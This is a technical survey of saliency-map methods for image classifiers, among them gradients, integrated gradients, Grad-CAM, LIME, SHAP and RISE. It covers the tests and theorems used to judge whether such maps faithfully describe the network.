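Gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show one for a photograph of a gazelle, in which the bright dots only roughly follow the animal. One possible reason is that the slopes fluctuate between pictures that are almost the same. The researchers moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with a little added noise, which looks identical to a person. The network labelled every picture along the way correctly, but the slopes at a single pixel changed considerably. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of n noisy copies:

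SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) × [M_c(x + noise₁) + … + M_c(x + noiseₙ)]

Smilkov and colleagues found that about 50 noisy copies of the image were enough, with noise at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They picked these settings by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. A cleaner map may look better without describing the network more accurately, and they concede that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

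Colouring the map also involves choices. The slopes can be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a bright ball on a dark one, so Smilkov and colleagues prefer to ignore the sign for photographs. The sign is informative on MNIST, where the digits are always white. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the most extreme values, because otherwise a few pixels would leave the rest of the map almost black.

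Slopes have a more basic defect. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this through integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline b, usually a black picture, fades in the real picture and averages the slopes on the way:

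IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here F is the class score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. These attributions add up to the change in the score, F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

The product f = x₁ × x₂ makes a good test case. At the point (2, 3), the output is 6. The slope for x₁ equals the value of x₂, so it is 3, and the slope for x₂ is 2. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope for x₁ climbs from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by 2, the distance that x₁ travels, gives 3. For x₂, the average slope is 1 and the distance is 3, which also gives 3. Other methods and baselines give different answers:

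| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. All three baselines in the table have an output of exactly zero, yet depending on the baseline, the credit goes to x₁, to x₂ or to both equally. With a black baseline, which seems natural for photographs, the factor x_i − b_i is zero wherever the picture is black, so a black ball on a white background gets no attribution even if the network recognised it correctly. Random noise could also serve as a baseline, though Sundararajan and colleagues say that black may show edges more cleanly.

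The straight line is also a choice. If x₁ first rises to 2 while x₂ stays at 0, and x₂ rises afterwards, x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 6. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with other paths. Completeness holds on all of these paths, so it can't be used to choose between them.

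Adding up the attributions provides a check on the arithmetic. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. For the product, 20 steps give each input 3.15, for a total of 6.3 instead of 6. A user who sees that the total is 5% too high can increase the number of steps.

### Coarse grids from a late layer

Pixel maps are detailed, but they may hardly depend on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, gave nearly the same map for either animal. Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses the activations of a late convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all positions in channel A_k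 to get the channel's weight, α_k. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

α_k = average over all positions of ∂S_c / ∂A_k

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

In Grad-CAM, for example, one channel may have an activation of 4 in the upper left cell and a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another has an activation of 5 in the lower right and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the upper left and −1 in the lower right. Grad-CAM displays the 2 but replaces the −1 with zero, so a viewer can't tell evidence against "cat" from no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because maps that kept them sometimes covered more than the chosen class.

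The user of Grad-CAM has to choose a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used networks whose last convolutional layers have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. The program stretches this grid to the size of the picture, which gives the coloured blobs their smooth outlines. Maps from earlier layers separate the classes much less well. To get more detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which brings out the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

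*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on maps of this kind. Most of the methods still use a weighted sum of channels but obtain the weights differently. Score-CAM, for example, covers the picture except where a channel is active and takes the resulting class score as that channel's weight, without using slopes. LayerCAM uses the positive slope at each cell instead of one average for the whole channel, so it can collect finer detail from earlier layers.

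### Attention and relevance in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional channels to add up. They cut the picture into patches, often 14 by 14 of them, and turn each patch into a vector called a token. An extra classification token gathers the information for the final prediction. In each attention layer, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and several sets of weights, called heads, work side by side. It is tempting to read these attention weights as importance scores. Attention rollout combines them across the layers by multiplying matrices:

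rollout = (I + A₁) × (I + A₂) × … × (I + A_B)

A_b holds the attention weights of layer b, averaged over its heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents each token's own vector passing through the layer unchanged. In the resulting matrix, the row for the classification token has one score per patch. The formula doesn't depend on the class, so a picture of a cat and a dog gets the same map whichever animal the user asks about. It also doesn't distinguish patches that raised the class score from patches that lowered it. Kibria and Lafond (2026) still find the map informative for the CUB photographs in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, because each photograph has only one labelled bird.

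Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the class score. It passes each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, to the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer.

Transformers complicate this procedure, partly because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output. If these are −1,000 and 1,001, their sum is 1, and the proportional rule turns a relevance of 1 into relevances of −1,000 and 1,001. The total is still correct, but values this large would dominate the map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescale the two shares to keep them within bounds. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by the slope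 of the class score with respect to that weight, keep the positive results and average them over the heads. These averages replace A_b in the rollout formula. The relevance and the slope both depend on the class, so the map does too.

For pictures with two objects, Chefer and colleagues' method produced a different map for each object, while rollout and older forms of LRP produced nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM also produced different maps, but Chefer and colleagues found them unconvincing. Grad-CAM is hard to apply to transformers because only the classification token feeds the final classifier, so the slopes for all the patches are zero at the last output. They had to apply it to the last attention layer instead. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) gives an example in which rollout and Grad-CAM highlight both dogs in a picture although the prediction concerns only one, while relevance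 propagation highlights the correct one.

### Hiding parts of the picture

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which first cuts the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture with random segments greyed out and records the class score f(z) for each. Here z is a row of 1s and 0s that stand for visible and hidden segments. LIME then looks for a simple weighted sum that imitates the network on these copies:

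g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

LIME chooses the weights w to minimise the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so copies with little missing count most. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows at most K segments, for example ten, to have non-zero weights.

The fit can be inaccurate even for a picture with only two segments. Suppose the class score is 6 when both segments are visible and 0 otherwise. If all four possible copies count equally, the best fit is g = −1.5 + 3z₁ + 3z₂. It predicts 4.5 instead of 6 for the complete picture and −1.5 instead of 0 for the empty one. A different σ changes these numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the network is highly non-linear even near the original picture, but they point out that LIME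 can measure how well g fits and show the result to the user.

The segmentation limits what LIME can express. If a cat's ear and head fall into one segment, they share one score. If the segments are very small, hiding a single one may barely change the prediction, because its neighbours still show the cat. LIME segments images with Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares this algorithm with alternatives to test how much the explanation depends on it. The colour used to fill hidden segments also matters, since grey hides a red bus better than it hides a grey elephant. Showing and hiding segments can't explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

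Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score in a more principled way. A program reveals the segments one by one and credits each with the change in the score when it appears, then averages the credits over all possible orders. In the two-segment picture, whichever segment comes second gets all 6 points, so both average 3. For M segments, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

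where S runs over all sets of segments without i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that, once the user has settled how to represent hidden features, no other additive scores satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the prediction. Missing features must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, the feature's score must not fall.

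These conditions are reasonable, but they don't make every other division wrong. For example, for the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all the way along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

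Fifty segments have more than a thousand trillion subsets, so programs sample them. Kernel SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, fits a linear model as LIME does but uses different weights, which make the result approach the Shapley values. A copy with k of M segments visible gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from M. With ten segments, a copy that shows only one segment counts 70 times as much as a copy that shows five, and so does a copy that hides only one. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to a nearly empty copy.

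SHAP also needs values to replace hidden segments. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average score over everything the hidden part might contain, given the visible part. This average is very hard to compute for photographs, so programs use shortcuts, such as filling the gap with values from other training pictures regardless of what the visible part shows. The resulting image may combine half a cat with half a car park, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar mixtures distort the attributions.

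RISE does without segments. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw random 7 by 7 grids of 0s and 1s, enlarge them to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shift each one by a random amount. Multiplying the picture by such a mask darkens parts of it to black. With N masks m₁ to m_N, the score of pixel p is

S(p) = [f(x × m₁) × m₁(p) + … + f(x × m_N) × m_N(p)] / (N × average mask value)

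A pixel's RISE score is roughly the average class score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. In the two-segment example, both segments score 3 if the masks hide each with probability one half. A third segment with no effect would score 1.5, the average over all masks, so RISE scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and the network has to process the picture once per mask. Some maps were still noisy, especially where objects varied in size. The researchers also warn that whatever replaces the hidden pixels can mislead the network, which may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring the pixels avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often guess small blurred details from their surroundings.

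### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a network finds both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. The map locates the error, but the researchers had to infer the likely cause, that the training data contained few black sheep.

Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they are nearly identical. If the first map seems to explain the husky label, the second explains the flute label equally well. According to Rudin, this happens often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. Readers don't notice the similarity because researchers usually print only the map for the correct label. The maps could be identical for every class even if the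 model were always wrong.

Part of this criticism applies only to some methods. In the example above, Grad-CAM gives the cat and the dog different maps. Smilkov and colleagues compare two classes by bringing their maps to the same scale and subtracting one from the other. Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues review, explains why one class scored higher than a similar one, which is often what people want to know about two species of bird. Applied to the husky, these techniques would show which regions, if any, favoured "husky" over "flute".

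Signed scores give more information than unsigned ones. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries. A map without signs would have marked the whole lesion. In Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the slopes to find regions that count against a class, such as a dog when the class is "cat".

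Even a signed, class-specific map doesn't show which property of a region mattered or how the regions work together. For example, the product x₁ × x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3), and integrated gradients from (0, 0) give each input 3 in both cases. If x₁ falls to 0, the product drops to 0 but the sum drops only to 3. The two maps are identical even though only the product requires both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

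A saliency map can suggest what a classifier has learned, but people need other evidence to confirm it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They suspected that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The training pictures supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, which was further evidence.

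### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely mostly on methods from 2016 to 2020. Kibria and Lafond list integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and attention rollout as tools for probing models. They compare vision transformers using rollout and a gradient-weighted version inspired by Chefer's later work. Eshghi and colleagues see a shift from maps of one class in one coarse layer towards maps that compare classes, combine layers or use a transformer's tokens.

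Relevance propagation for transformers is also developing quickly. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) traces relevance to the signals that encode each patch's position, which earlier versions ignored. Maps made from these signals alone performed about as well as those of AttnLRP, an established method, and covered objects more completely. *HiLRP* (2026) proposes another way to keep the total relevance constant, and *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed.

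Grad-CAM remains a common choice in applied work. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) use it in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* to check whether a small network designed for phones responds to the signer's hand or to the classroom behind it. They caution that a map's plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful to the network, so they also check whether hiding the highlighted regions lowers the score and whether scrambling the network's weights changes the map.

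## Tests of whether saliency maps describe the classifier

Most tests of faithfulness are variants of the two that Ahmed and Syfullah ran on their sign-language maps: hiding the highlighted pixels and scrambling the network's weights. Researchers need these tests because nobody has a correct map to compare with, and people tend to judge a map by whether it highlights what they would look at themselves. For example, a map can highlight a bird even though the network relied on the sky behind it. If the map highlighted the sky instead, it would look wrong but might accurately describe a poor classifier.

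Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a convincing appearance is weak evidence that a saliency map describes the classifier. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. For some methods, the maps were strikingly similar to the filter's output, even though the filter uses no network or training data.

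### Scrambling the weights

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a trained network, randomised the weights of its last layer and computed the maps again. They then randomised the layers below one at a time, recomputing the maps at each step, until the whole network was random. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

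Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed, as did its product with Grad-CAM, which brings out details such as a cat's stripes and ears. These maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so they could hardly help anyone find a fault in a particular network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions still resembled the original. But the signs of the attributions became arbitrary almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the correlation with the original map fell to zero when signs were included. The resemblance persists because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which comes from the picture alone.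 With a black baseline, this factor puts the digit's shape into every map of an MNIST image.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, applied this test to 40 apple pictures. After randomizing the final classifier's weights, it found that the new Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, while the SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75. The SmoothGrad correlation rose to 0.81 when one more block was randomized, and fell to 0.32 only when deeper blocks were randomized too. Much of the SmoothGrad map therefore came from low-level structure in the picture, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

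### Disputes over the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test can reject an accurate method. The digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, and accurate maps of the two would look alike. They changed the task by deleting the bottom half of about every second digit and training a network to tell damaged pictures from undamaged ones. On an undamaged digit, guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network.

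The verdict also depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares the maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so they count as very different. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method which draws random dots would therefore get excellent marks. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

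A smooth map can cause the opposite confusion by seeming to fail a randomization test even though its top-ranked patches have changed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network that produces its own importance map. After the network's weights were randomized, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, but only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth of one map were in the top tenth of the other, close to the 10% expected by chance.

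Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely while the lower layers are intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whether their weights are learned or random, so an accurate map leaves the lake dark in both cases. In many networks, skip connections also let signals bypass a scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of such a network, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. They then compared the maps with the effect of blurring parts of the picture. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation matched this effect much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients did, which is nearly the reverse of the scrambling results.

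In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to scramble the network from the bottom up and average each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before the comparison. This reduces gradient methods' advantage somewhat and slightly narrows the largest gap between methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

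The other repair does without a similarity measure. It scrambles all the weights at once and computes how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the old map) / entropy of the old map

The entropy comes from a histogram of the attributions. With two bins, a map that has 90% of its pixels in one bin has an entropy of 0.325. If scrambling spreads the pixels evenly between the bins, the entropy rises to 0.693, and the score is 1.13. A map of pure noise has about the same entropy before and after scrambling, so it scores about zero, as it should.

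Binder's argument about intact lower layers no longer applies once every weight is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument still does, because even an untrained network may respond most to the only object in the picture. If a method's maps stay much the same after full randomization on several different tasks, that is therefore strong evidence against the method, while one failure on MNIST is weak evidence. Passing the test proves little, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still give the user no useful information.

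### Removing the highlighted pixels

A more direct test changes the picture instead of the network. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised the deletion curve. A program blanks out pixels in order, from the highest score in the map to the lowest, and records the class score as it goes. If the map is faithful, the class score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose a picture has four regions and a class score of 0.9. If removing the regions in one map's order gives scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.275. If a second map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.575, so the first map is better. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

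When patches of a picture are blanked out, the network's score may drop because it has lost evidence or because it was never trained on pictures with blank patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first drop was mainly a reaction to the damage.

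Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this observation:

1. Compute a map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train five new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures and average their test accuracy.

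Removing the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and retraining the classifier should reduce accuracy more when the map is better. On all three image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

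Those results do not show that the maps misdescribed the original network, because ROAR tests a newly trained one. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its red wing, and a map correctly marks the wing. When the wing is removed, a new network can learn to use the beak instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is gone, which is partly why they test several levels of removal. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels held, which may differ from how much the original network used them.

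The retrained networks can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which images are labeled by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the program blanks it out, and the new network infers the label from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, which makes the good map look useless.

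Rong and colleagues separate the two kinds of information in an equation. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the picture after the gaps have a new filling. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. Only the first term on the right concerns the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the shape of the hole, and the third can cancel it. But if the hole is filled with a colour that occurs nowhere else, the mask can be read from the picture, so the third term is zero and cancels none of the second.

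Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise, to make the gap hard to see. Retraining then changes the results so little that ROAD omits it, saving up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also ranks methods consistently whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first, whereas earlier tests often gave contradictory rankings. This consistency is an improvement, but rankings that agree can still be wrong. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the filling works only for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

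### How the filling changes the ranking: breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much these choices matter on medical scans. They trained a vision transformer to sort MRI scans of single breasts into three classes, which were no lesion, benign and malignant. The data comprised 1,022 scans, of which 116 served as the test set. They then ran the deletion test on each map, removing 5% of the patches at a time, with four kinds of removal. Three of them painted the patches black, white or in the darkest shade of the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels alone and stopped the transformer from using those patches. Lower scores are better:

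| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest shade | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients first. With black patches, all the methods score within about 0.01 of the random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps beat the random order by almost 0.1. A hospital that ran only one of these tests could conclude that saliency maps are worthless for this network or that they work well, depending on which test it ran.

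Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did best overall, but their order depended on how the removed patches were filled and how much of the curve was scored. With attention masking, they tied over the full curve, but rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals, at 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM. These differences are well within the margins of error. Both methods beat the random order by more than the margins of error, except with black patches.

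Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding strange pixels. They also say it separates the methods more clearly, but this is a weaker reason because nobody knows how much the methods really differ. They point out that earlier work also unfairly compared plain attention maps, which ignore the class, with Grad-CAM, which receives it. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain attention rollout at 0.413. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. The test is still valid, because a map of a poor classifier should still describe that classifier, but the ranking may differ for a stronger one.

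### Pictures in which the cause is known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using artificial data in which they decide which features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so this entirely wrong ranking passed the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless features, or 75% of the total.

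Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy on the same kind of picture, so a faithful saliency method should highlight the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this.

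For photographs, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. In the examples they show, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves of the combined image for a random network.

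These results count in favour of guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, on a few examples, in pictures where the right answer is a large separate object. Both methods passed, so the tasks could not show which is better. Researchers who plant a cause know what a network needs in order to do well, but only a nearly perfect score shows that the network has learned to use it. The network for paired photographs was right about 77% of the time, and it might have used the baboon to work out which half to ignore.

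### What additive attributions cannot guarantee

Better tests would not remove every doubt, because some questions have no answer in the map at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the class score responds when one feature changes a little. The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete. The attributions add up to the score of the picture minus the score of the baseline, or minus the average score if there are several baselines.
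2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
3. The feature can take every value within some distance of its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
4. The set of possible models is rich. It includes models that behave in any way the user might ask about inside the range and follow straight lines outside it.

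Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises. A black baseline normally satisfies the third, and ordinary neural networks satisfy the fourth. Under these premises, the theorem implies that no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A rule's sensitivity is its worst success rate among models that have the behaviour in question, and its specificity is its worst success rate among models that have the contrasting behaviour. Their sum is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with one half for each.

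An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the user asks how the score changes between 0.4 and 0.6. The four models below depend only on this pixel, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Each model's score follows straight lines between the listed values.

| Score near 0.5 | At 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution |
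|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Falls | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Stays level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rises | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The pixel gets the same attribution in the first three models, even though brightening it raises the score in one, lowers it in another and has no effect in the third. The last model behaves exactly like the first within the range, but the pixel's attribution is zero. The attribution depends on the score at the far-away baseline, which the user did not ask about. Linearity extends the argument to many pixels, because each pixel in a larger model of this kind gets the same attribution as it would alone.

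The failure can also occur in functions without odd bends. At (2, 3), integrated gradients gives the same attributions for the product x₁ × x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ from the previous section, although setting x₂ to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the sum only to 3.

The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions could in principle be more informative on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For single pixels in 20 test pictures, they checked whether the attributions revealed which way the score would move if the pixel changed, and whether it would move much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. So were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, though those three sometimes did much better on tables of data. The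 image experiments are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem, because single pixels rarely matter much and people read regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

The result also leaves a good deal open. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers the question perfectly, because a slope is a statement about small changes. Grad-CAM and RISE are outside the theorem, since their scores do not add up to the class score, although this does not make them reliable. And anybody who can run the network can simply try the change and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues work out the cost for a model whose score cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature. To detect a change of more than ε when one feature moves by up to δ, n random trials have a sensitivity of at least

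1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials already give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, however, and ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, need about 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90%. A network can run that many pictures quickly, but nobody could test every combination in a whole photograph this way. The user has to decide what to ask first.

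### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which concerns rankings of features for a whole model. A ranking cannot be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained with another random seed, and complete if retraining changes which of two features the model relies on more. Complete here means that the ranking puts every feature in order, whereas completeness in Bilodeau's sense means that attributions add up. Such a change can happen when two features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on either. If one model relies more on feature A and its retrained version more on B, a faithful ranking puts A first for one and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both.

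The argument is four lines long, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified it and about 300 related results. While translating their assumptions into Lean, Caraker and colleagues found two contradictions that they had missed on paper. They surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. They mistakenly write that Bilodeau's theorem shows completeness and linearity to be incompatible, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

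Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the theorem gives a reason to expect different maps from two networks with the same accuracy. A map can still be faithful to one particular network, which is normally its only purpose. But it is risky to read the map as a fact about the pictures or the disease, because a retrained network might have used something else.

### Maps that someone has manipulated

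People can also change a map on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite two early attacks on saliency methods, one by Ghorbani's group and one by Kindermans's. Poolpol and colleagues cite later work by Zhang's and Dombrowski's groups, in which invisible changes to a picture altered its map. Such attacks are possible because slopes can change sharply under invisible noise, the instability that SmoothGrad tries to average out. An attacker looks for noise that moves the highlights to a chosen place.

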